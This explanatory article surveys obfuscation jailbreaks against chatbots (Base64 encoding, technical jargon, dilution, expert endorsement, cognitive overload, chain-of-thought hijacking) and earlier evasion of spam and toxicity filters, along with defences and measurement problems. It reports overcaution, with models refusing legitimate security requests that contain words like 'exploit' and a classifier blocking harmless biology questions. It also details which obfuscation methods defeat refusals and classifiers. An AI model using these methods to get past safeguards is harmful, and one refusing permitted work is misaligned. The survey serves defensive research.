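# Jailbreaks by jargon and information overload: a history of obfuscation attacks on language models and the defences against them

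## How chatbots refuse requests and what obfuscation changes

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content that its safety training or filters are meant to block. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text across an enormous body of writing. Their developers then train them to follow some instructions and refuse others. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and many of the early ones asked the model to play a character with no scruples. Other jailbreaks use obfuscation, which changes how a request is presented but not what it asks for. A model that refuses a request in everyday English may answer it when it is written as dense technical prose or placed among a dozen other tasks.

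### Where a request can stop

One of the two places a harmful request can fail is inside the model. By the end of pretraining, the long first stage of learning, a model can explain a great many things, including some its developer doesn't want it to explain. In later safety training, the developer shows the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. The refusals come from the same network that would otherwise have answered, and that network was trained on far fewer examples of refusing than of everything else.

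A classifier, a separate model or component that labels an input or output as allowed or not, can also stop a request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks its Claude Fable 5 model for help in a restricted area. They run on every request, and according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, they check everything the model reads, including files and search results. They can stop an answer before its first word or partway through. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a program calling the model receives the same status code for a classifier's block as for the model's own refusal, and only an extra field gives the classifier's category.

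The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attack the main model without the safeguards that surround it in production, so the scores measure only trained refusal. OpenAI adds that its classifiers make jailbreaking much harder in practice. A bad score on such a test shows a weakness in the model, but it doesn't show how often a ChatGPT user would succeed.

Either layer can also produce false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or flags. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that asking "What is protein?" was enough to switch a user to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut biology-related switches by about 85%. A safeguard that refuses everything stops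 every jailbreak, so a claim about how many attacks a safeguard stops means little without its false-positive rate.

### How to boil an egg, several ways

Take the question "How do I boil an egg?" Here it is again, four times:

- `SG93IGRvIEkgYm9pbCBhbiBlZ2c/`
- "What duration of immersion in water at 100 °C suffices to coagulate the albumen and, optionally, the vitellus of an intact hen's ovum?"
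- "Name the capitals of Peru, Chad and Norway, convert forty miles to kilometres, explain how to boil an egg, find three rhymes for 'lamp', and list your answers from shortest to longest."
- "The National Breakfast Council advises every adult to learn to boil an egg. Following its guidance, how do I boil one?"

The National Breakfast Council is fictional. A cook who understood all four would give the same answer each time, adding some geography for the third. People who write about jailbreaks often treat these techniques as the same, but the techniques alter different things.

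The first is encoding, here in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. It replaces the characters, so nobody can read the result without knowing the code. The second changes the register, the variety of language a text is written in. It replaces the vocabulary and syntax, but an educated reader can still follow it. The third is dilution, which leaves the request in its original words and surrounds it with other material. The fourth is an appeal to authority, which leaves the request in plain view and adds a reason to comply.

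"Information overload" spans this division because it covers obfuscation by length, density or added tasks, so it could describe both the scholarly egg and the diluted one. The term also implies a theory that the extra load makes the model less able to recognise the harmful request. Actual attacks also combine different kinds of obfuscation. One example is InfoFlood, a 2025 attack written in dense academic prose.

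### Counting successes

Nearly every result in this field is an attack success rate, or ASR: the share of attempts that a study's judge counts as successful jailbreaks. The judge is the person or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set this out formally. An attack turns a plain request $P$ into a rewritten one, the model returns a response $R$, and the judge $J$ outputs 1 for success and 0 for failure. If each of $n$ requests gets one attempt, then

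$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(R_i;P_i).$$

The judge compares the response with the *plain* request, so an essay on the word "vitellus" would count as a failure even though it responds, in some sense, to the scholarly egg question.

Most of these studies assume black-box access: the attacker can send text and read replies but cannot see the model's weights or training data. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) also barred attackers from changing the developer's standing instructions or editing the conversation history. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) went further and allowed only one message. Anyone with an account can use an attack that works under those limits.

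Attack success rates (ASRs) often aren't comparable, partly because they depend on which judge decides whether an attack succeeded. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated judges over the same outputs. On 520 responses from Llama-3-8B, one judge gave an ASR of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%, while a human annotator found 5.0%. The first judge missed answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews. The second flagged a batch of replies that were mostly refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs. Some judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, while others count only text that could plausibly do harm.

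Even a judge with steady overall accuracy can mislead. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the judge catches a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures, then the expected result is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems, so the measured failure rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other.

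The number of tries matters at least as much. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts with probability $1-0.99^{392}\approx0.98$. One published method took 392 samples per request and was compared with a rival that got only one. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B fifty times each, at a setting that makes its replies more random, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success. That is a high baseline for a rewriting scheme to beat, although some of the 160 "harmful" requests were for things like tips on using adult dating apps.

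### The kinds of rewriting, measured apart

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that the four kinds behave differently. Xie, Qi and colleagues wrote 440 requests, across 44 topics, that a developer might want a model to refuse. They then rewrote each request in 20 ways and gave the rewrites to eight models. Three of the 20 ways correspond to a change of register, an appeal to authority and an encoding (the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet). The table shows the share of plain requests that each model fulfilled, and the change in percentage points after each rewrite.

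| Model | Plain | Technical terms | Expert endorsement | Caesar cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +19 | +60 | +16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +15 | +52 | −14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | +10 | +27 | −21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | +10 | +27 | −33 |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | +17 | +61 | −18 |
| Vicuna-7B | 35% | +13 | +38 | −32 |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | +16 | +20 | −67 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | +8 | +16 | −67 |

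Technical vocabulary raised compliance on all eight models, by 8 to 19 points. An expert's endorsement raised it more on every model. The cipher lowered compliance on seven models because they could not read it and replied with nonsense. Compliance rose on GPT-4o, which could read the cipher.

The rates for plain requests look alarming partly because the 44 topics include some like legal advice, which most models give freely and most people would want them to give. Replies to rewritten requests are harder to judge, because some models merely repeated a translated request and some persuasive rewrites drew bulleted lists that looked helpful but weren't. The judging still deserves more trust than usual, because Xie and colleagues trained their judge on human labels that covered such cases. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with people and 100 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 81, while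 searching replies for stock refusal phrases scored 37.

Encoding can also make a model's harmful answers less useful to the attacker. *Jailbreak-Tuning*, a 2025 paper on attacks through further training, compared how often models refused with how useful their harmful answers were. For many attacks that relied on ciphers and rare languages, the answers scored worse than the low refusal rates would suggest. The paper says the encoding probably lowered the quality of the responses. Scholarly English should lower it much less, since models read and write it fluently.

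### Two explanations from 2023

Most later papers start from the explanation in *Jailbroken* of why rewriting a request works. Wei and colleagues at Berkeley tried 30 methods, including a control that left the request unchanged, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The main test used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the two companies' own safety testing. They labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer, or unclear if the model misunderstood or went off topic. GPT-4 answered one of the 32 unchanged requests (3%).

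Their first explanation is competing objectives. Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set the first two aims against the third. When the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its reply with a set phrase of eager agreement, it answered 22% of the harmful requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was a neutral greeting. The model was trained to follow innocuous instructions like this one, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows eager agreement.

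The second failure mode is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some kinds of text in which it has never learned to refuse requests. In the main example, GPT-4 answered 34% of requests encoded in Base64. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and 91% of its responses were unclear because it couldn't follow the encoding. GPT-4's ability to read Base64 made it more vulnerable to this attack. Wei and colleagues also classed dilution as mismatched generalisation. When they buried the request among random other ones, GPT-4 answered 44% and Claude answered 47%.

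From this they argued that making models bigger would not solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what developers optimise for, which size doesn't change, and every new skill adds another kind of text for safety training to cover. They also argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it guards. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request written in it. They also doubted that patching individual tricks would be enough. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, seemingly because Anthropic had trained it to, but at least one of the other methods worked for each of the 32 requests.

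The experiments are good evidence that the attacks worked but weaker evidence of why. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their safety-training data, so Wei and colleagues inferred that it contained no Base64, partly because the models answered requests written in Base64. They concede that their confirmation is indirect. They also did not grade the answers for accuracy, and with 32 requests, each one changes a score by about three percentage points.

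### What each predicts for jargon

If mismatched generalisation is the main cause, jargon should work without an excuse or cover story, because pretraining includes a great deal of scholarship while the harmful requests in safety training are presumably blunt. Models that understand jargon better would be more vulnerable unless their safety training kept pace. Adding harmful requests written in scholarly prose to safety training should close the gap for that style, but perhaps not for bureaucratic prose.

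The competing objectives explanation, by contrast, predicts that jargon alone should do little. The effect should come from what accompanies it, either a task to complete, such as analysing or translating a passage, or a respectable purpose. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies phrases such as "for research" as examples of competing objectives. On this view, a request in plain English with a good academic excuse should work nearly as well as one written entirely in academic style, and training on more examples in that style would not remove the pressure to comply.

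The SORRY-Bench figures partly support both mismatched generalisation and competing objectives as explanations. Technical terms alone raised compliance in every case, as mismatched generalisation predicts. Endorsements raised it further without disguising the request, which fits competing objectives better.

In a cruder version of the mismatch, models have learned to refuse certain words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned competition in defending computer systems, where every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. If refusal works this way, jargon helps an attacker when it replaces an alarming word with an obscure one, but it should make refusal more likely in computer security, where the technical terms are themselves alarming.

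Particular words probably explain only part of why a chatbot refuses. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that replacing the single most refusal-prone word in a harmful request made small open models refuse less often, but the harmfulness of their responses rose by at most 0.04 on the scorer it used. By contrast, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used harmful requests rewritten to look merely vague, among other things, to try to steer a small Google model towards a different stated reason for refusing. The vague rewrites had no measurable effect, and the paper suggests that a model keeps giving a safety refusal to a request it recognises as harmful, however the request is phrased. Jargon would then work only if it prevented the model from recognising the harm, but this is a guess about one model.

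Later work mostly does not choose between mismatched generalisation and competing objectives as explanations. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) attributes the effect of verse mainly to the first and that of analytical story tasks to the second, but says both probably operate at once. Galisai and colleagues built their benchmark to exploit both by putting each harmful request into an unfamiliar style and a scholarly task. A high success rate on such items shows that the combination works, but measuring the effect of each part would require varying the style and the task separately.

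## Evading spam and toxicity filters before chatbots, 2004 to 2021

Spammers were padding their messages with innocent words about twenty years before researchers buried harmful requests among random ones to get them past GPT-4. The spammers were trying to evade statistical filters, which became common after the programmer Paul Graham published *A Plan for Spam* in 2002. Graham argued that spammers could get round any other barrier but still had to deliver their message, so software that recognised the message would stop them. The filter he described combined the spam probabilities of individual words and missed fewer than 5 spams per 1,000.

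### How a filter adds up words

The most popular kind of statistical filter, naive Bayes, learns from mail that people have already sorted. For each word, it compares how often the word appears in spam with how often it appears in legitimate mail. The method is "naive" because it treats every word as separate evidence, as if seeing "credit" told you nothing about the chance of seeing "card". In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, wrote the score of a message with words $w_1,\dots,w_n$ as a sum:

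$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word adds a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose, for example, that spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the first term is 0, and that the threshold is also 0. A message containing "refinance" (+3) and "guaranteed" (+2) scores 5, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds ordinary words such as "Tuesday" and "umbrella", each worth −0.5. (With natural logarithms, such a word is about 1.65 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam.) Ten of these words bring the score to exactly 0, and an eleventh brings it to −0.5, so the message gets through. The two suspicious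 words still count in full, and the recipient can still read the offer.

### Finding the right innocent words

The hard part of disguising spam with innocent words was choosing them. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that random dictionary words helped spammers little because they were about as likely to appear in spam as in legitimate mail. Misspelling suspicious words backfired because hardly anyone but a spammer writes "V1agra". Graham's filter gave that spelling a spam probability of 0.9998, compared with 0.9848 for "Viagra".

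John Graham-Cumming, who worked on the POPFile spam filter, tested padding more systematically and presented the results at the 2004 MIT Spam Conference. According to his later account, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), adding random words got only 0.04% of the altered messages through the filter. He then tried an attack with feedback. Each message carried a remote image that revealed whether it had got through, and a second filter learned from the results which words helped. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had found a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter.

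The words that got spam past Graham-Cumming's filter included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". One poster in *spam classification breaker*, a February 2004 mailing-list thread, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. The same words would not help a spammer writing to someone else, which is one reason personal filters were hard to beat. Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical, and blocking remote images was enough to stop it.

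Lowd and Meek studied filters that many people share, where the same good words work on everyone. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later ones. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but chooses the weights specifically to separate spam from legitimate mail. They set both to block 10% of legitimate messages, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling errors. They then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. The table gives the lowest estimate for each way of choosing words.

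| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common in ordinary English | 898 | 845 |
| Common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
| Found with about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Found with more than 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words made a message look *more* like spam, probably because so many spammers had already used them. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but an attacker who could test messages against it needed far fewer added words to get spam past it, because it gave a few words very large weights.

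Filters also differed in what they counted. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu made 1,000 variants of one short spam, each with 100 common English words added. The SpamBayes filter classed 943 as legitimate, while CRM114 let none through, perhaps because it looked at sequences of words as well as single words. One spam is weak evidence for comparing filters, and Graham-Cumming notes that critics objected to the test messages' minimal headers, since most real filters rely heavily on header information.

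### Retraining on padded spam

The obvious defence is to collect padded messages, label them as spam and retrain the filter. In Lowd and Meek's test, naive Bayes blocked 63% to 87% less spam when the messages were padded, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. After retraining on padded messages, both filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had originally blocked unpadded spam, because the words that spammers overused no longer counted as signs of legitimate mail. But Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster than the spammers' search for new words.

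The filter also had to be trained on the padded spam itself. When Wittel and Wu trained SpamBayes on the original spam without the padding, 735 of the 1,000 variants with common words still got through.

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, tested the attack on a larger collection of 36,674 messages. They added 500 good words to half of the spam. Three standard filters that had caught more than 98% of spam before the attack now caught between 50% and 57%. A filter that missed only the padded messages would score 50%, so almost every padded message got past the worst of the three. Retraining helped here too. Once the training spam contained thirty good words per padded message, adding more padding to new spam made it easier to catch. Jorgensen and colleagues warn that this works only if the new spam uses the same good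 words as the old.

Jorgensen and colleagues' own defence sorted a message's words into suspicious, neutral and innocent groups, judged each group separately, and blocked the message if any group looked like spam, so innocent words could no longer cancel out suspicious ones. With 500 words added, the share of spam caught fell only from 96% to 93%, even though the filter had never seen padded spam in training. But in a test where the attacker knew the training data and exactly which words the filter used, the researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

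Another experimental filter ignored every word except the suspicious ones. Padding spam with innocent words then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 76% of spam, because it could no longer use those words as useful evidence that a message was legitimate.

Retraining has its own risk, because spammers write much of the training data. In 2008, Nelson and others showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a filter unusable. The attacker fills spam with ordinary words, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail.

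### Toxic comments

In early 2017, Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that learned to score how "toxic" a comment was from comments rated by panels of ten people. *The New York Times* planned to use it to flag abusive comments for human moderators. Within weeks, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues slightly changed the spelling and punctuation of nine abusive phrases from Perspective's website (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). The phrases' scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%, although people could still read the insults.

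Perspective also scored harmless phrases as toxic. When Hosseini and colleagues negated the same nine phrases, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%, with "It's not stupid and wrong" at 83%. The scores apparently depended mostly on words such as "stupid" and "wrong", so misspelling an insult could get it past the filter, but negating it still left a high score. Nine phrases are too few to estimate an error rate for ordinary comments, but they show that relying on individual words can cause both kinds of error.

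Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested seven hate-speech detectors in *All You Need is "Love"* and explicitly linked their work to good-word attacks. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hate speech a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Adding 10 to 50 common words to hateful posts cut one neural network's score from 0.70 to 0.27. Removing the spaces between words cut it to 0, because that network read whole words and treated each post as a single unknown word.

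Retraining worked against padding but not against the removal of spaces. The network scored 0.68 on new padded posts after training on padded ones, but only 0.02 when the same was done with posts without spaces, because it could learn only to recognise each exact string. Detectors that read individual characters did much better. Removing spaces lowered one detector's score from 0.75 to 0.54, and retraining restored it to 0.75.

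By then, Google had updated Perspective, and the spelling changes from 2017 worked less well. Gröndahl and colleagues took the same nine phrases, removed the spaces and added the word "love". Every score fell below 0.40, into the range Perspective labelled "unlikely to be considered toxic". The update had apparently done more to block the published tricks than to fix the underlying weakness.

Gröndahl and colleagues trace the padding problem to the difference between *presence* and *prevalence*. A post is hateful if any part of it is hateful, but a classifier usually decides by what the whole text most resembles. They suggest going back to keyword methods, which look only for hateful words. That would resist padding, but a similar approach had caused Jorgensen and colleagues' filter to miss a quarter of the spam. Keyword methods also can't distinguish abuse from ordinary swearing. Perspective's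 score for "You are great" rose from 0.03 to 0.82 when Gröndahl and colleagues added a swear word.

The detectors also did badly on undisguised text when it came from unfamiliar collections. Two-class detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.86 on the kind of data they were trained on, but between 0.11 and 0.51 on other collections. Some of that gap reflects disagreement about what counts as hateful, since one collection labelled personal attacks and another labelled racism and sexism.

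### Retraining against people

Random padding is a fairly crude attack. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) instead paid people online to write messages that they considered offensive but that a classifier would pass as safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on 1,000 successful messages and asked people to beat the new version, for three rounds in all.

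The volunteers swore much less when they had a classifier to beat. About 18% of offensive messages contained profanity without one, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. In a sample from the first round, more messages relied on figurative language (19%, up from 11%) or knowledge of the world (14%, up from 8%). The volunteers had moved from altering words to expressing the same hostility in different words, which is closer to a change of register than to a misspelling.

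The final classifier had an F1 score of 67.6% on the volunteers' messages, compared with 41.8% for one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. Each new version necessarily scored zero on the next round's messages, because a message counted only if it beat that version. The volunteers' average scores fell from round to round, which is better evidence that retraining made their task harder. Retraining also lowered performance on the original collection of Wikipedia comments from 83.3% to 78.0%.

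In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues scaled up the method to about 40,000 entries over four rounds and again found that later models were harder to trick. In the same year, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues built *HateCheck*, a set of tests for 29 separate abilities, because a good average score on familiar data can hide particular weaknesses. They found critical weaknesses in two popular commercial detectors.

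Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins found in *Critical Perspectives* (2023) that Perspective had marked weaknesses even after a further update in 2022. The service closes on December 31, 2026. One reason Jigsaw gives in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* is that AI has advanced and fewer people now need a standalone tool.

### Where chatbots differ

Like the earlier filters, chatbots tended to respond to surface cues rather than meaning. Some models refused legitimate computer-security requests because they contained words like "exploit", much as Perspective rated negated insults as toxic. Retraining on known disguises has the same weakness in both cases, since the attacker can switch to another disguise.

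A spam filter doesn't have to understand a message, because a person will read it, but a chatbot has to understand a request before it can answer. That is why the Caesar cipher mostly backfired in SORRY-Bench, and why the eleven-word example doesn't apply directly to chatbots. A chatbot that answers a diluted request has found the request among the padding but failed to refuse it. A separate classifier, such as the moderation services that developers later used with chatbots, is more like a spam filter, because it can misread a text and pass it to a model that reads it correctly.

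Some of the old defences are also harder to use for chatbots. Graham-Cumming thought it vital to give spammers no feedback, but a chatbot replies to everyone, including people testing it. Personal filters forced a spammer to find different good words for each recipient. Many people use the same chatbot, so a trick that one of them finds may work for the rest.

Rewriting has become much easier, too. In 2003, Graham thought that rewriting spam in less suspicious language was the only trick likely to succeed, but that spamming software couldn't do it: "It would take AI to do that." He also expected neutral language to reduce spammers' sales, because their customers seemed to need capital letters and exclamation marks to persuade them to buy, whereas a chatbot will answer a prompt without them.

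## Experiments on overloading language models, from 2023

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Cognitive Overload* that a demanding prompt could disguise a request so that a chatbot would understand it but not refuse it. They took the idea from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller introduced in 1988. People's working memory, which holds information while they use it, has a small capacity, and they reason worse when a task exceeds it. Xu and colleagues suspected that a model's safety behaviour might fail in a similar way.

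### Languages, veiled words and backward reasoning

Xu and colleagues tested ten small open models and an early 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model ChatGPT then used. They took their harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 instructions, and MasterKey, a set of 55 questions on prohibited topics.

They first translated the requests into as many as 52 other languages. Most of the models, including ChatGPT, complied more often the further a language's word order was from that of English. The researchers also tried short conversations in two languages. When a harmless English question was followed by a harmful one in another language, the models often answered the harmful one, and on some models this worked better than the foreign-language request alone. When the languages were swapped, so that the harmful question was in English, the models mostly refused. Both conversations mix languages,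 so if the mixture itself overloaded the model, refusals should have dropped in both. The language of the harmful request seems to be what matters, as mismatched generalisation would predict.

The second experiment reworded the requests. Plain paraphrases did not generally help the attack, but replacing the most sensitive words with neutral ones raised the attack success rate against ChatGPT on AdvBench from 0% to 32%. This result fits better with models refusing partly because of particular words than with overload, since a neutral synonym is no harder to read than an alarming word.

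In the third experiment, models had to reason from effect to cause by explaining how a stated outcome could have come about. Xu and colleagues described this as a competing objective. It had the largest effect on ChatGPT. The table shows success rates on AdvBench, with and without two defences: showing the model two examples of refusals, and adding a safety reminder to its instructions.

| Model | Plain request | Effect to cause | With example refusals | With reminder |
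|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.2% | 43.5% | 0.0% | 49.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.1% | 50.2% | 35.5% | 74.1% |
| MPT 7B Instruct | 93.1% | 93.8% | 93.2% | 98.0% |
| MPT 7B Chat | 5.4% | 45.2% | 37.0% | 37.4% |
| Guanaco 7B | 33.3% | 83.8% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| ChatGPT | 0.0% | 88.3% | 42.6% | 61.7% |

The examples stopped the attack on Llama 2 and halved its success on ChatGPT, but did little to protect some of the other models. The reminder made the attack more successful on four of the seven. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that safety instructions can backfire by adding to the load, but a one-sentence reminder seems too short to have had that effect here.

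These success rates are rough. Xu and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so a reply could count even if it explained the outcome without giving any harmful advice. Their list of refusal phrases included the word "illegal", so a harmful answer that warned the act was illegal would count as a refusal. As a check, they used two models trained on human preferences to score some of ChatGPT's answers to translated requests. The answers scored about as low as known harmful ones, but the two models also give low scores to unhelpful text.

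Llama 2's low rates are also less impressive than they look, because the Llama 2 models refused far more often than the others when the researchers asked for French translations of harmless questions with a sensitive phrase inserted.

Other researchers got past GPT-4's safety training in 2023 by writing to it in ciphers. Encoded text looks abnormal, so software can flag it without understanding it, whereas veiled wording and jargon read as ordinary prose.

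### Extra tasks and limited memory

None of the three experiments measured load. In *Cognitive Overload Attack*, Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi (2024) tried to measure it and made the hypothesis more specific. They supposed that a model has something like a limited working memory, and that extra tasks placed before a question use some of it up. If the question is harmful, the model's safety behaviour and general knowledge then compete for what remains. They expected the model to favour general knowledge because using it takes less effort than applying safety rules.

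To test the first part, the researchers borrowed a method from psychology. When people do two tasks at once, their performance on the second tends to fall as the first gets harder. The researchers gave models 100 harmless questions, each after an increasing load of irrelevant tasks, and had three other models grade the answers. The grades fell as the load increased (*t* = 3.12, *p* = 0.0048). These figures correspond to a test on 24 pairs of scores, presumably the averages of four models at six steps, so the evidence is weaker than 100 questions would suggest.

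They also asked models to write code that would draw an owl or a unicorn. The animals became less recognisable as the load increased, and eventually some of the code stopped working. In the test with questions, two weaker models often answered as if they had been asked how to make a cake, an example used elsewhere in the prompt.

Performance on harmless tasks does fall, but the loaded prompts also disguised the question, and a model that misreads the disguise will answer badly however much memory it has. In the drawing test, both Gemini models failed as soon as the researchers disguised the request, before they added any other tasks.

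The attack succeeded on 211 of 232 harmful questions with GPT-4 and on all 232 with Claude 3 Opus, but it is less clear that load was the cause. Upadhayay and colleagues plotted cumulative successes against load, and a cumulative total can't go down. For Claude 3 Opus, 213 of the 232 successes came at the lightest load. GPT-4's results on a second set of 100 questions fit the hypothesis better, with no successes at the two lightest loads and 42 at the third. In both cases, the attack could try several paraphrases of each question at up to six loads, so some successes may reflect the number of attempts.

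The judging adds more uncertainty. Upadhayay and colleagues report that changing the judge altered the results significantly, and that success rates were lower when the judge could call a reply neutral. No person checked the replies systematically. Some of the paraphrased questions had also become harmless because the model that wrote them had safety training.

The researchers also gave the same prompts to Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier, and it failed to flag the harmful inputs. The classifier didn't have to carry out the extra tasks, so they can't have used up its memory as the memory hypothesis describes. A simpler explanation is that the text was unfamiliar.

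Upadhayay and colleagues cite both mismatched generalisation and competing objectives in support of their account, rather than as rival explanations. That makes the account hard to test, because almost any successful jailbreak would be consistent with it. None of their prompts relied on scholarly language, which *InfoFlood* (2025) later treated as a form of information overload.

### Does the rest of the model suffer too?

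Overloading a model should make it worse at every task, including the harmful one. A jailbreak is only useful if the answer is competent, so the overload has to be heavy enough to prevent a refusal but light enough that the model can still answer well. This could work, but it assumes that refusing takes more effort than answering.

The best measurements of how much jailbreaks reduce a model's ordinary performance come from Anthropic. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice science questions and counted how many the models still answered correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%.

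Some results favour the overload hypothesis. Scores fell more when a jailbreak added more text (a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match), even among the nine jailbreaks that used no cipher. Scores also fell by 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning, compared with 12.0% on the one that needed the least. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complicated jailbreak may take up capacity the model needs for reasoning, but they did not test this directly. They call the link with reasoning suggestive because they had only five sets of questions.

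Much of Haiku's loss occurred simply because it couldn't decode some of the ciphers. The experiment also didn't measure how far each model's refusals fell alongside its scores. It shows that long, complicated prompts can make a model worse at science questions, but not that refusals fail for the same reason.

Mismatched generalisation predicts many of the same results as overload, since each added task presumably makes a prompt less like the requests in safety training. The two explanations differ more clearly in their predictions for more capable models. These should resist better if the problem is limited capacity, but may do worse if it is a gap in safety training, as GPT-4 did with Base64.

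The evidence is mixed. Upadhayay and colleagues' original prompts failed on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was good at spotting the hidden questions, and the researchers needed new ones to reach a success rate of 53%. *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compared short requests with long, multi-part ones on two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. With the long requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.5% to 4.0% on the smaller model and from 29.2% to 0.6% on the larger. The larger model lost more of its refusals, although it should have had more capacity to spare. The models may also have had different safety training, so neither comparison is conclusive.

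### Long reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, found that more reasoning could make a model less safe, although developers had hoped it would give models more chance to notice a harmful request. They gave the open model s1-32B 100 harmful requests and varied how much it reasoned. It complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning short, 51% when they left it alone and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. The last figure may partly reflect the encouragement itself, which is another instruction that works against refusing.

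Their full attack had models do a long stretch of harmless puzzle-solving before answering the harmful request. It succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests with four commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. On GPT-5-mini, it succeeded 72% of the time at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. Those rates come from only 50 requests, so the highest and lowest differ by four requests.

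Zhao and colleagues explain the attack by "refusal dilution", which doesn't require the model to run out of anything. They looked inside Qwen3-14B, an open model, and compared its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gave them a direction $v$, scaled to length 1. They could then measure the refusal signal for any prompt as

$$R=\langle h,v\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the model's internal activity at the last piece of the input and the brackets denote how far $h$ points along $v$. Removing this direction raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it to harmless requests cut compliance from 94% to 1%. This is good evidence that the signal helps to control refusal in this model.

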